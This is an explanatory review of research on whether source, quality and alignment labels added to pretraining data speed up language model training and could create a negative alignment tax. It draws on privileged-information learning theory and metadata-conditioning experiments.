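# Evaluative Labels in Pretraining Data: Their Effect on Training Cost and the Alignment Tax

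## What would it mean for an alignment label to speed up training?

An evaluative label is a judgement that a developer attaches to a piece of text before a language model trains on it. It may be a score for how well the text is written, a tag that marks it as harmful, or a short comment on what is right or wrong in it. Developers usually attach safety labels to change how the finished model behaves. Such labels might also make training cheaper, because a model might need less text to reach a given level of ability, much as a student may need fewer books if a teacher has written remarks in the margins. If safety labels had this effect, the savings in training would offset part of the work of making a model safe.

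### How pretraining works and what it costs

A language model is a neural network that, given a stretch of text, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are short words, parts of longer words and punctuation marks. Most of the models in *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report by the K2 Team at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, have a vocabulary of 250,624 tokens. In pretraining, the first and longest stage, the model starts with random parameters (the numbers that determine its predictions) and is trained on trillions of tokens of web pages, code and scientific papers. At each position, the model predicts the next token, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly to make the token that actually follows more probable.

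The standard measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. For a text of T tokens z₁ to z_T, it is

L = − Σ log p(z_t | z₁, …, z_{t−1}), summed over t = 1 to T.

With natural logarithms, a token adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it a probability of one half, 4.61 if the probability was one in a hundred, and nothing if the probability was one. Researchers often average the loss over tokens and report the exponential of that average, called the perplexity. A perplexity of 13 means that the average loss is the same as if the model were always choosing among 13 equally likely tokens.

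Developers measure training in tokens or in compute, the number of arithmetic operations. A common rule of thumb, also used in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), is C = 6NT, where N is the number of parameters active for each token and T is the number of tokens. The largest model in *K2-Horizon* uses 23.6 billion parameters per token and was pretrained on 15.1 trillion tokens, which gives about 2.1 × 10²⁴ operations. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, describes a model with 23.4 billion active parameters and 23.8 trillion pretraining tokens, which gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Both figures are rough, because the rule fits best when a model uses all its parameters for every token. For a model of fixed size, though, training on a third fewer tokens takes a third less compute.

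Two more stages follow pretraining. Midtraining keeps the same objective but uses a smaller, more carefully chosen set of texts, about 1.9 trillion tokens for the largest *K2-Horizon* model. Post-training then makes the model a useful assistant, using example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring program rewards success. Pretraining has traditionally used most of the compute. It took 90–95% of the compute for the base models (the models before post-training) in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), and *Olmo 3* (2025) reports up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, compared with 100 billion for midtraining. But post-training no longer uses only a small amount of compute. Reflection's reinforcement learning run produced over 100 million attempts at tasks in four weeks, on about 10,500 processors. A label that cut pretraining compute by a third would therefore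 cut total training compute by less than a third.

### One document, four labels

Take an invented blog post for landlords:

> When a tenant moves out, photograph the worst patch of carpet and bill them for the whole room. Most people never ask for a receipt.

A developer could attach any of these labels to it.

| Label | What the model would see | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Source address | Source: landlord-tips.example | Descriptive label |
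| Quality grade | Quality: medium-low | Quality label |
| Harm tag | Harm: 3 out of 5 | Alignment label |
| Moral comment | This advice works only because tenants do not know what they may ask for. I would not charge someone for damage they did not cause. | Alignment label |

A descriptive label gives the origin or topic of a text but no evaluation of it. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) labelled each document with the domain name of its source website.

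A quality label grades how well written and informative a text is. Cui, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective X Training*, had a judge model (the model that writes the labels) score documents from 1 to 5 on writing style, expertise, educational value, factual density and efficiency. They converted the overall score into one of five grades, from low to high. A clear and accurate manual for fraud could earn a high grade.

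An alignment label records whether the text is safe, honest or morally acceptable. The two in the table follow those that Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) used in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*. Their classifier rated every document from 0 (safe) to 5 (very harmful), and they treated a rating of 3 or more as harmful. A language model given a written list of values then added a first-person comment, averaging 53 tokens, to about a tenth of the documents.

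Labels with the same form can be of different kinds. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) placed a "good" or "bad" tag before each sentence or line of training data. The tag was an alignment label in one experiment, where it concerned offensive language, and a quality label in another, where it recorded whether a line of Python code followed the official style guide. A label's kind also does not limit what a model can learn from it. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained with web addresses formed a better internal representation of document quality than models trained without them, although an address contains no grade. A good result with addresses or grades is therefore a reason to test moral labels, but it cannot replace that test.

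### Before the text or after it

A developer can prepend the label, so that the model predicts the text given the label, or append it, so that the model must predict the label from the text. The chain rule of probability relates the two:

log p(label, text) = log p(label) + log p(text | label) = log p(text) + log p(label | text).

The total surprise is the same whether the tag comes before or after the post, but the model learns to make different predictions. Putting "Harm: 3 out of 5" before the landlord's post makes the advice to bill for the whole room a little less surprising. Putting the tag after the post doesn't help the model predict the post itself. To predict the tag, the model must already have detected that the advice is dishonest.

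Gao and colleagues left the tokens of the prepended label out of the loss, as did Fan and colleagues, so the label served only as a hint. Cui and colleagues included those tokens, so their models also learned to predict the grade. An appended label must count towards the loss, because there is no later text for it to help predict. Predicting the label is then a second task with an auxiliary loss, and any benefit must come from what the model learns in order to do it.

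Minder and colleagues combined the two positions. They inserted each comment at a random point inside the document and based it only on the text before that point. The model therefore predicts the comment from the first part of the document, then predicts the rest with the comment in its context.

### Three claims that can fail separately

The alignment tax is the extra money or time an aligned system requires, or the capability it lacks, compared with an otherwise similar unaligned one. For example, safety training adds to the tax when it uses extra compute or makes the model worse at mathematics.

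The alignment tax is negative when the aligned system is cheaper or more capable than the alternative. The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that a negative tax is better than a tax of zero because competition would then push developers towards alignment methods.

An alignment label that sped up pretraining could produce a negative tax. For that to happen, three things must be true:

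1. The label lowers the cost of reaching a given capability.
2. The gain remains in a label-free test, in which the model receives no label.
3. The gain comes from the label's moral content.

Many labels do not lower the cost of training. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), by Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi, found that full web addresses sped up pretraining, while quality scores and broad topic labels made no noticeable difference. A label can also improve alignment without lowering training cost. Minder and colleagues report better behaviour with capabilities generally preserved, so the alignment tax was low but not negative.

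The compute used for labeling also counts. Reading a token without training on it takes about 2N operations instead of 6N, where N is the model's parameter count, so a judge model one tenth the size of the trained model would add about 3% to the compute if it read the whole corpus once. A larger judge can add much more. Gao and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter model write a topic for every document, which took about 1,500 processor hours, roughly as much as pretraining their own 1.6-billion-parameter model.

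An alignment label has to help a model that is later used without it, because people who use a chatbot do not send a harm tag with each question. Such a label is what Vladimir Vapnik and Akshay Vashist called privileged information, which a learner has only during training. Gao and colleagues showed how easily a gain can disappear when the information is missing at test time. A model that saw web addresses throughout training averaged 50.3 on ten benchmarks when tested without them, against 55.7 for ordinary training. Removing the addresses for the last 10% of training, which they call the cooldown, raised the average to 56.7.

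Cui and colleagues matched the scores of ordinary training with up to 2.8 times less compute, but their models needed a prefix at test time describing the desired quality. Without the prefix, they performed about as well as the baseline. The gain is still useful in practice, because a developer could put such a prefix before every prompt. It is evidence that the label makes the model easier to steer, and weaker evidence that the model learned more from each page.

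**Moral content.** A label can help for reasons unrelated to its meaning. When Gao and colleagues replaced each address with its own random string, the average was again 56.7, so grouping the documents was enough. A harm tag also groups documents, and might speed up training in the same way if two arbitrary symbols replaced "harmful" and "harmless".

A reader's comment under *The case for a negative alignment tax* makes a general version of this objection. A technique invented for alignment may improve capability through a part that works just as well without any alignment aim. The commenter argues that capability would probably not have suffered if the people who rate a chatbot's answers had rewarded only helpfulness and ignored harmlessness. If so, a developer can keep the benefit and drop the moral part, and the tax on that part is zero or positive.

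### What "faster" can mean

Researchers call training faster when, after the same number of tokens, the model has a lower loss or higher benchmark scores, or when it reaches the same scores with less compute. In the main comparison by Gao and colleagues, which used models with 1.6 billion parameters, the answer is different for each of these three measures.

| Training run | Tokens | Perplexity (lower is better) | Average of ten benchmarks |
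|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 160 billion | 13.2 | 55.7 |
| Addresses, then cooldown | 160 billion | 13.3 | 56.7 |
| Standard, longer | 240 billion | 12.9 | 56.7 |

The addresses left perplexity unchanged or made it slightly worse. They raised the benchmark score by one point at equal training tokens, and they cut the training needed to reach a score of 56.7 by a third.

Estimating a one-third saving in compute from a one-point difference in scores calls for some caution. Benchmark scores rise slowly late in training, and the standard model needed 80 billion more tokens to gain that point, so a small error in the scores produces a large error in the estimated saving. Gao and colleagues ran each experiment only once, though they argue that the variation between runs should be low. On a broad mix of training data, the standard models of Cui and colleagues needed 1.8 to 3.1 times as much compute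 to match the labelled ones in coding. They never matched them in mathematics, so the saving there cannot be calculated.

Loss can also mislead in the other direction, falling when the model has learned nothing extra, because a prepended label provides information about the text that follows. For an ideal predictor, the label reduces the total loss on a document, on average, by no more than the information it contains. A harm tag with six levels contains at most log 6, or about 1.8 nats. Spread over 1,000 tokens, the average document length in the corpus of Minder and colleagues, that is less than 0.002 nats per token, under a tenth of the difference in loss between perplexities of 13.2 and 12.9. A harm tag could therefore make training much faster only by changing what the model learns from the text.

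Longer labels can contain more information about the text that follows. A full web address often contains words from the page's title, and a two-sentence comment may repeat the text's main point. Fan and colleagues saw the training loss fall visibly faster with prepended addresses, which they attributed to the model copying upcoming words from the address. Across the other labels that improved benchmark scores, they found no clear relation between those scores and the training loss.

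Benchmarks are the better guide to ability, but an average hides differences between them. In the comparison by Gao and colleagues, the one-point average gain at 160 billion tokens included a 5.2-point rise on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, and a 1.6-point fall on Social IQA, a test of social reasoning.

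## Can information seen only in training make learning faster?

Statisticians studied information seen only in training, which they call privileged information, well before large language models existed. Their theory shows that it can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs, but only under demanding conditions.

The framework is called learning using privileged information (LUPI). Vapnik first described it as "learning using hidden information" in an afterword to one of his books, and Vapnik and Vashist (2009) developed it in *A new learning paradigm*. In ordinary supervised learning, the learner receives pairs (x, y), where x is an input and y is the correct answer. In LUPI it receives triplets (x, x*, y), where x* is the privileged information. *SVM+* (Gavrilov, 2012), a set of slides on the 2009 paper, gives a medical example in which x is a patient's current symptoms, y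 is the outcome of a treatment after a year, and x* is how the symptoms developed over the first three months. A doctor with a new patient has only x, so the learned rule must work from x alone, and x* can only affect which rule the learner chooses during training.

Privileged information can take almost any form. Early experiments, recounted in *Toward Privileged Foundation Models* (Ding and Akoglu, 2026), paired images of handwritten digits with short poetic descriptions. Those descriptions are a distant precedent for written comments on pretraining documents.

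### Predicting which examples are hard

Vapnik's first algorithm for LUPI, SVM+, extends the support vector machine (SVM). An SVM sorts inputs into two classes, +1 and −1, by the sign of a score w·x + b, where w contains one weight per input feature and b is a constant. Training looks for weights that give every +1 example a score of at least 1 and every −1 example a score of at most −1. Real data rarely allow this, so each example i has a slack ξᵢ, the amount by which it falls short. If the correct class is +1, a score of 2 gives a slack of 0, a score of 0.3 gives 0.7, and a score of −0.5, a misclassification, gives 1.5.

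The ordinary SVM solves this problem:

minimise ½‖w‖² + C Σ ξᵢ

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every example i.

Slack measures how hard an example is for the chosen rule, and the constant C sets how heavily slack counts. The SVM has to estimate one slack for every example, so with 10,000 examples and 50 features there are 10,051 unknowns, although only 51 of them define the classifier.

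SVM+ predicts the slack from the privileged information instead. It replaces ξᵢ with w*·x*ᵢ + b*, where w* and b* are a second set of weights:

minimise ½(‖w‖² + γ‖w*‖²) + C Σ (w*·x*ᵢ + b*)

subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − (w*·x*ᵢ + b*) and w*·x*ᵢ + b* ≥ 0 for every example i.

The constant γ limits how complex the slack predictor can become. If x* has 10 features, the problem now has 62 unknowns, regardless of the number of examples. After training, the developer discards w* and b* and keeps the classifier.

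Suppose a patient's symptoms suggested recovery, but an unrelated infection in the second month led to a bad outcome. An ordinary SVM is trained only on the symptoms and the outcome, so it can't easily distinguish an exception from a flaw in its rule. SVM+ can use the three-month record to predict a large slack for this patient and avoid changing the rule to fit this case.

This approach assumes that examples that are easy or hard given x* are also easy or hard given x, as Sharmanska, Quadrianto and Lampert (2014) explain in *Learning to Transfer Privileged Information*. If the two difficulties are unrelated, the predicted slacks make the learner focus on the wrong examples.

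### From 10,000 examples to 100

The case for a large speed-up depends on how quickly a learner's excess error shrinks. Excess error is the error rate of the rule the learner chose minus that of the best rule available to it.

When the best rule makes no mistakes, a single mistake is enough to reject a candidate rule. A rule with a true error rate of 1% passes 100 examples without a mistake about 37% of the time, and 500 examples less than 1% of the time. The number of examples needed, n, therefore grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the excess error the developer will accept. Equivalently, excess error falls in proportion to 1/n.

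Learning is slower when even the best rule makes mistakes. Suppose the best rule is wrong 20% of the time and another is wrong 21% of the time. One mistake no longer rules out a rule, so the learner has to compare two measured error rates. With n examples, each rate fluctuates by about √(0.2 × 0.8 / n), which is 4 percentage points for 100 examples and 0.4 points for 10,000. Excess error now falls only in proportion to 1/√n.

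True slacks would remove the difficulty. If the learner knew how badly the best rule does on each example, it could again reject any candidate that did worse on a single one. Ignoring constants and logarithmic terms, the two rates imply these sample sizes:

| Excess error | Examples needed at 1/√n | Examples needed at 1/n |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

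Sharmanska and colleagues use the same figures, 100 examples instead of 10,000, to explain the appeal of SVM+. The constants can be large in practice, so the table illustrates the rates but does not predict how many fewer examples a learner would need. The table also assumes an oracle that supplies the true slacks, and real privileged information is at best a substitute for that oracle.

### Conditions for the faster rate

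Pechyony and Vapnik (2010), in *On the Theory of Learning with Privileged Information*, worked out when a substitute is good enough. They studied a simplified relative of SVM+ called Privileged ERM. ERM stands for empirical risk minimisation, which means choosing the rule with the lowest average loss on the training data. Privileged ERM chooses two functions together: a decision function h, which works from x, and a correcting function φ, which works from x*. For each example it adds up

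(1/C) · loss(φ) + [loss(h) − loss(φ)]₊,

where [t]₊ equals t if t is positive and 0 otherwise. The second term penalises h only where it does worse than φ indicates it should.

Their proof of the 1/n rate requires the following:

- **Feasibility.** For at least one available correcting function, some decision function has an equal or lower loss on every possible example. Pechyony and Vapnik consider this a mild requirement.
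- **Imitation.** One of these correcting functions has exactly the same loss as the best decision function on every possible example.
- **Separation.** When a correcting function looks better only because no decision function can match its losses, the average shortfall is larger than some fixed amount.
- **An easier joint problem.** Learning h and φ together must itself be a problem with a fast rate, and the sample must be large enough for that rate to apply.

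The imitation condition is the hardest to meet, because the privileged information has to reveal where the best decision function will fail, and by how much. When the information is too poor to do this, the guarantee still tightens at a rate of 1/n, but towards the loss of the best feasible correcting function, which can be higher than that of the best decision function.

Pechyony and Vapnik also constructed a case in which the method provably helps. The inputs are four points on a line, and each rule splits the line at a threshold. The best rule has an error rate of ¼ − 2ε, and a second, very different rule has an error rate of ¼ + ε. Because the two are nearly tied, ordinary learning stays at the slow rate until the sample exceeds about 1/(18ε²), or roughly 56,000 examples when ε is 0.001. The teacher arranges the privileged information so that the second rule is no longer a close competitor,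 because any correcting function it can match has an error rate of at least ½. The fast rate then applies from 12 examples onwards. The gain comes from breaking the near-tie, and the teacher in this example knew which rule was best.

Part of Pechyony and Vapnik's theory relied on a false assumption, that the capacity of the joint problem is the sum of the capacities of its two parts. Capacity here means the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of functions can label in every possible way. *On the Capacity Limits of Privileged ERM* (Sharoni and Sabato, 2023) constructs two classes of capacity d whose combination has capacity 3d, not 2d, and proves a corrected upper bound of about 14 times the sum. The paper also shows that, for losses that count only right and wrong answers, the best available guarantee for privileged ERM can be better than the best one without privileged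 information only if the capacity of the correcting functions is at most about 2.25 times that of the decision functions.

This limit affects short and long labels differently. Functions of a six-level harm score have a capacity of at most six, so they easily satisfy it. Functions of a free-text comment can have a very large capacity, so this type of guarantee may be unavailable for them. However, the result covers only the worst case for a single algorithm. Sharoni and Sabato note that privileged information could still make the computation easier when the learner optimises a smoother loss, as neural networks do.

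### From a teacher model to a student model

SVM+ uses the privileged information only to estimate how difficult each training example is. In *Learning Using Privileged Information*, Vapnik and Izmailov (2015) describe two ways a teacher can speed up learning: correcting the student's idea of which examples are similar, and transferring knowledge directly. In direct transfer, the learner first finds a good rule that uses x* and then tries to express that rule in terms of x.

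Lopez-Paz, Schölkopf and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying distillation and privileged information*, turned this into a method that works with neural networks, called generalized distillation. A teacher model trains with access to the privileged information and produces a probability for each possible answer. A student model then trains on x alone to minimise

(1 − λ) · loss(correct answer, student) + λ · loss(teacher's probabilities, student),

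averaged over the examples. The weight λ, between 0 and 1, sets how closely the student imitates the teacher. Before computing the probabilities, the method divides the teacher's scores by a number called the temperature. Scores of 4 and 2 for two classes give probabilities of 88% and 12% at a temperature of 1, and 62% and 38% at a temperature of 4. These softened answers show the student how close a case was, which a bare "class 1" does not.

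A student can also learn its teacher's mistakes. To limit this, *A Generalized Meta-loss function for regression and classification using privileged information* (Asif, Dawood and Minhas, 2018) reduces the weight on imitating the teacher for examples where the teacher's answer is far from the correct one. The problem is harder for a developer who relies on a judge model, because there is often no correct answer to check a moral label against.

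### Do the gains last?

In *Rethinking Knowledge Transfer in Learning Using Privileged Information*, Provodin, Katsimerou and colleagues (2024) repeated several of the experiments that had supported LUPI and found that most of the gains disappeared when they trained the comparison models for longer or on more data.

In one synthetic experiment by Lopez-Paz and colleagues, each input had 50 random features, and the privileged information was the exact signed distance to the boundary between the two classes, before noise was added. With 200 training examples, generalized distillation reached 95% accuracy and an ordinary model reached 87%. Provodin and colleagues found that the ordinary model reached 92% with 500 examples, 94% with 1,000 and 95% with 2,000, where it matched generalized distillation.

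In another experiment, the teacher was trained on 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits and the student on versions shrunk to 7 by 7. The student had an advantage after 50 passes through the data (epochs) but soon lost it when all the models continued training. The student also needed a teacher that had already trained for 50 epochs, so the method had not saved computation even at that point.

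Provodin and colleagues also examined TRAM, a network with two output heads on top of shared layers. One head receives the privileged information and trains the shared layers. The other head learns to predict without it and is the only one used at test time. TRAM learned faster than an ordinary network in a synthetic test, but it learned just as fast when they replaced the privileged information with a vector of zeros, which showed that the gain came from the architecture.

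They then compared the methods on four real datasets:

| Dataset | No privileged information | Generalized distillation | TRAM | Teacher, with privileged information at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat Buyers | 63.1 | 62.9 | 62.9 | 73.2 |
| Heart Disease | 61.6 | 61.1 | 61.6 | 67.4 |
| NASA near-Earth objects | 90.3 | 90.3 | 90.3 | 91.4 |
| Smoker or Drinker | 69.1 | 69.1 | 66.5 | 73.1 |

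The scores for the first two datasets use a ranking measure on which random guessing scores 0, and the scores for the last two are accuracy. The teacher's scores show that the privileged information was useful to a model that had it. In the shopping data, for example, it recorded whether shoppers had clicked on an item or put it in their basket, which helps a great deal in predicting a purchase. But neither method passed that advantage on to a model without that information.

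These results are strong evidence against expecting a better final model. They are weaker evidence against a speed-up, because a speed-up would also produce a gain that disappears with more training. In the synthetic experiment, distillation with 200 examples matched the ordinary model trained on 2,000. Pretraining also usually stops when the budget runs out, while the model could still learn more. The need for two controls carries over to pretraining. A developer should count the teacher's compute and repeat the run with a meaningless label in place of the real one.

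### Newer evidence from tables and theory

Ding and Akoglu's own system, PIQL, is the most direct attempt to speed up pretraining with privileged information. It trains tabular foundation models, neural networks that read a table of data and make predictions about new rows without further training. PIQL's models detect outliers, rows that don't fit the rest of the table. Developers usually pretrain such models on synthetic tables, so they know exactly how a program generated each one, but they normally discard this knowledge.

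A preliminary study with a two-layer model compared three grades of information. The tables came from mixtures of Gaussian distributions, which form overlapping clusters of points.

- **Bronze:** summary statistics of each column, such as its mean and variance.
- **Silver:** the true mean and variance of each cluster.
- **Gold:** for each row, the true mean and variance of the cluster that produced it.

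Training loss fell faster and further with each step up from bronze to silver to gold. However, all three models had their information at test time too. That is realistic for bronze, because anyone can compute the statistics of a new table, but not for silver and gold, because nobody knows the true clusters behind real data. Ding and Akoglu present those two as a proof of concept. Only the "transferred" variants of the silver model were tested without this information. During their training, a student network learns to reconstruct the information from the table, and its estimates gradually replace the true information. These variants performed about as well as the silver model.

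In the main experiment, a ten-layer model trained on tables from five families of generators, with an encoded description of the generator as privileged information. On 57 real datasets, Ding and Akoglu found no significant difference between PIQL after 650 epochs and an ordinary model after 920, or between PIQL after 700 and an ordinary model after 1,050. This suggests that PIQL needs around 30% fewer epochs, but the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the models were equally good. The count also excludes the separate training of the network that encodes the generator descriptions. The benefit disappeared when Ding and Akoglu encoded the same descriptions with standard text-embedding models.

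*Quantifying the Value of Privileged Information Using a PAC-Bayesian Approach* (Bokov, Schmitt and colleagues, September 2026) is a theoretical paper that offers a way to estimate the value of privileged information before choosing a learning method. It separates the information's potential from its realization. Potential is how much better a learner would do if it always had the information than if it never had it. Realization is how much of that advantage remains once the information is gone.

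PAC-Bayesian theory gives upper bounds on the error of a learner that starts with a prior, a probability distribution over possible rules, and updates it with data. The measure of potential is based on the quantity

Z = average over the prior of exp(−λ · training error of the rule),

where λ sets how strongly the data count. Z is large when many rules that seemed plausible beforehand fit the training data well. Bokov and colleagues compute Z with and without the privileged information and take the difference of the logarithms, ΔZ. The bound for the learner that always has the information is tighter exactly when ΔZ is positive. For the model that people will actually use, a sufficient condition is ΔZ > λD, where D is the rise in training error when the developer takes the information away.

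In a test with two overlapping clusters and eight observations, where the privileged information was each point's cluster, ΔZ closely tracked the real gain on new data (a correlation of 0.91 across degrees of overlap). In a classification task with 50 examples, adding noise to the privileged information reduced both ΔZ and the gain in accuracy. Both tests are tiny, and in both the learned parameters carried over unchanged when the information was removed. They therefore support the measure of potential but provide little evidence about realization, the step that failed on the four real datasets in the 2024 critique. The theorems also require bounded losses, so they don't cover the log-likelihood losses used in the tests. Computing Z for a large language model would be very difficult.

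### Privileged text in a language model's context

The work closest to labelled pretraining is *On the Power of Context-Enhanced Learning in LLMs* (Zhu, Panigrahi and Arora, 2025). It defines context-enhanced learning as training in which helpful text appears in the model's context but does not count towards the loss. For a question x with answer y, the model sees the helpful text and then x, and training adjusts the parameters only to make y more probable. A prepended label fits this definition if the developer leaves its tokens out of the loss.

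Their test task is to translate a string of characters through a chain of invented alphabets. At each step, every character shifts one place to the left, and a phrasebook then replaces each pair of characters with a pair from the next alphabet. With five steps and ten characters per alphabet, there are five phrasebooks of 100 rules each. The model must produce the final string from the original without writing down the strings in between. Each output character depends on ten input characters, so examples alone reveal very little about any single rule.

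Zhu and colleagues used the 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2. They first taught it to use phrasebooks in general by training it on many random sets of phrasebooks, with one example from each set. Then they fixed one set for it to learn. During this second phase, the context contained the relevant phrasebook rules, with some omitted at random. In the best schedule, the share of omitted rules rose from 0% to 100% over the first 60% of training and stayed there. At test time, the context contained no rules.

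The model needed about a tenth as many examples as one that trained without phrasebooks. Even when only 20% of the rules were missing at any time, it learned to translate perfectly without them. It did no better than guessing when the rules were incorrect, when none were ever left out, or when training started from a model that couldn't use phrasebooks. If no rules are ever left out, the model can always look them up and doesn't need to learn them. A separate test confirmed that it learned only the rules whose absence had raised the training loss.

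The theoretical result compares the data needed with and without helpful text when there are d steps and each alphabet has n characters. Without helpful text, any learner that relies on averages over samples, as gradient descent does, needs at least n raised to a power proportional to d, which grows exponentially with the number of steps. With helpful text, a search algorithm needs at most on the order of n⁶ · d · log d, which grows only slightly faster than linearly with the number of steps.

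The gap arises because the helpful text narrows down the cause of each error. If only one rule is missing, a wrong answer must be due to that rule, so the gradient clearly indicates the correction. The gradient becomes less accurate as more rules go missing.

The proof depends on strong assumptions. It concerns a simplified model that already translates step by step and only has to learn the rules. The upper bound for any number of steps uses a search procedure in place of ordinary training. For gradient descent, Zhu and colleagues proved a bound on the order of n⁴ for two steps only, and left the general case as a conjecture. The theorem describes growth with the number of steps and omits constant factors, so it does not establish the tenfold saving at five steps, which comes from experiments.

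A phrasebook is also far more helpful than most labels could be, because it contains the complete procedure for producing the answer. A label such as "Harm: 3 out of 5" gives almost no information about a document's next sentence. A written comment that explains a principle behind many documents could be closer to a phrasebook rule, but only if knowing the principle makes the text easier to predict.

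### When an alignment label counts as privileged information

In a 2016 post, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano discussed learning from side information, which is closely related to LUPI. In pretraining, y is the next token, x is the text before it and x* is the label. The theory and experiments suggest that an alignment label should meet four conditions.

1. The model has the label in training and does without it in use.
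2. The label contains something relevant to predicting the text that the model can't readily obtain from x. It may concern the next tokens themselves, or which passages are inherently hard to predict.
3. The model can turn what it gains from the label into better predictions from x alone.
4. The label does not depend on the model in training. Bokov and colleagues assume this explicitly.

Developers can meet the first condition by removing labels late in training or leaving them out at random. The phrasebook experiments suggest that this also helps with the third. A judge model that stays fixed throughout training meets the fourth, but a model that labels its own training data as it learns would not.

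A label computed from the text itself may barely meet the second condition, depending on how much of the document the judge model receives. If the judge receives the whole document and the label comes first, the label contains information about text the model has not yet processed, though a harm tag contains very little. If the judge receives only the text before the label, as with the comments in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, the model could infer just as much about the rest of the document from that same text. The label can then add only what the judge learned elsewhere, such as facts about landlords, deposits and honesty.

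That ingredient was enough in the synthetic experiment by Lopez-Paz and colleagues, where the privileged information was also computed entirely from x. It helped because the student had not yet learned the formula, and the benefit faded as the student received enough examples to learn it. Ding and Akoglu's theory draws a similar distinction between details of how a table was generated and statistics computed from the table. The details can help because the table does not fully determine them. The statistics can help only if the network has trouble computing them, and in PIQL the network still has them at test time. A harm score resembles the statistics, but a chatbot would not have it at test time.

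Another problem is that SVM+ works when x* indicates which examples are hard, whereas an alignment label such as a harm tag records whether a text is acceptable. The landlord's advice to bill for the whole carpet is dishonest, but it is written in plain English and easy to predict. A quality grade would suit SVM+ better as x*, because garbled or careless text is harder to predict. The advantage of a source address is that it comes from outside the text, so it can supply information that no judge model could compute from the text alone.

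## Do source and topic labels speed up pretraining?

Source addresses are the easiest labels to obtain, because the programs that collect web pages already record them. Developers usually discard them and train on the text alone. In several experiments, models trained with the addresses needed roughly 20–40% fewer tokens to reach the same benchmark scores as models trained without them. The gain in scores is small, about one point on average across benchmarks, and depends on how researchers test the model.

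### A marker for useful text

The idea that a source label could improve learning, as well as control a model's style, came from research on how many facts a model can store. For *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) generated biographies of fictional people, each with a birth date, a university, an employer and a few other details. Because they chose the details at random, they could calculate how many bits of information a model must have stored to recall them as accurately as it did. Models stored about 2 bits per parameter when each fact appeared 1,000 times during training, and about 1 bit when each appeared 100 times.

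Allen-Zhu and Li then added seven tokens of junk for every token of biography. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the models' capacity for those facts fell by a factor of 20. For a model with 100 million parameters, that is a drop from about 100 million bits to 5 million. When they put the same special token before every biography, capacity fell only by a factor of 2, to about 50 million bits. Nothing in the training set labeled the token as a sign of useful text, so the model had to learn this from the biographies that followed it.

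Allen-Zhu and Li compared the token to writing "wikipedia.org" before every paragraph from Wikipedia. But their experiment had only two sources, one entirely useful and the other worthless, whereas the usefulness of real websites varies by degrees. Repeating facts more often also recovered most of the capacity lost to junk. With 1,000 exposures to each fact, models trained with junk but without the token came within a factor of 1.3 of the capacity that models trained without junk reached after 100 exposures.

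### Addresses first, then a cooldown

Gao and colleagues tested the idea with real web pages. Their method is called MeCo, short for "metadata conditioning then cooldown", and works as follows:

1. For the first 90% of training, each document begins with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". The line contains only the domain name, without the part of the address that identifies the page.
2. The loss counts only the document's own tokens. In preliminary experiments, including the address tokens slightly lowered benchmark scores.
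3. For the last 10% of training, the documents have no addresses. Training otherwise continues as before, with the same schedule for reducing the size of each parameter update.

In the main experiment, which trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 160 billion tokens, adding web addresses raised the benchmark average from 55.7 to 56.7. Ordinary training needed 240 billion tokens to reach that score. Perplexity did not improve. Gao and colleagues also tried using a classifier to select the best 70% of a larger pool. This raised the average only to 56.0, but the dataset's builders had already filtered it with the same classifier.

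Without the cooldown, the model's average score fell to 50.3, and the drop varied widely by test. It scored 37.2 on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, compared with 64.8 for the standard model, but was only 1.4 points behind on PIQA, a test of physical common sense.

A small amount of unlabelled text prevents this. A 20% cooldown worked as well as a 10% cooldown, and a 30% cooldown was slightly worse. Spreading the unlabelled documents evenly through training, instead of saving them for the end, gave an average of 56.4.

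The model could still use web addresses after the cooldown. When Gao and colleagues put a suitable invented address before each test question, such as "www.factquizmaster.com" for elementary science, the model's average score rose to 57.2. The same addresses raised the standard model's average by only 0.1.

### How reliable is the saving?

Gao and colleagues trained each model once, so the one-point gain could be partly luck. To estimate the variation between runs, they took the standard model at 90% of training and finished it three times, with different data each time. The averages were 55.7, 55.5 and 55.6. This test captures only variation from the last tenth of training, so runs that start from different random parameters could differ by more.

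Just over half of the average gain comes from one benchmark, OpenBookQA, where the labelled model scored 5.2 points higher than the standard model. The mean gain on the other nine benchmarks is about 0.5 points. The standard model's OpenBookQA score moved between 43.8 and 50.2 during training, and was higher after 48 billion tokens than at the end.

The gain recurred in other settings, which is the best evidence that it is real. The average rose by 0.2 points for a model with 600 million parameters and by 0.6 for models with 3 billion and 8 billion. On two other collections of web text, C4 and RefinedWeb, 1.6-billion-parameter models gained 1.1 and 0.8 points. Counting the main experiment, all six comparisons showed a gain. If the labels made no difference, the chance of that would be 1 in 64.

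Scores during training suggest that the labels reduced the number of tokens needed by slightly less than one third. The labelled model averaged 55.4 after 112 billion tokens and 56.1 after 128 billion, so it passed the standard model's final score of 55.7 with 20–30% fewer tokens. This may understate the saving, because it compares a labelled model partway through its training schedule with a standard model that had finished.

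The size of the gain also depends on how well the developer has set up ordinary training. Training programs often pack several documents into one sequence, and in the simplest setup the model can use an earlier, unrelated document when it predicts a later one. Gao and colleagues blocked this in their main runs. When they allowed it, the standard model's average fell to 55.0, while the labelled model's barely changed, at 56.6. The labels then appeared to add 1.6 points, but the developer could have gained 0.7 of those without labels by blocking the use of unrelated documents.

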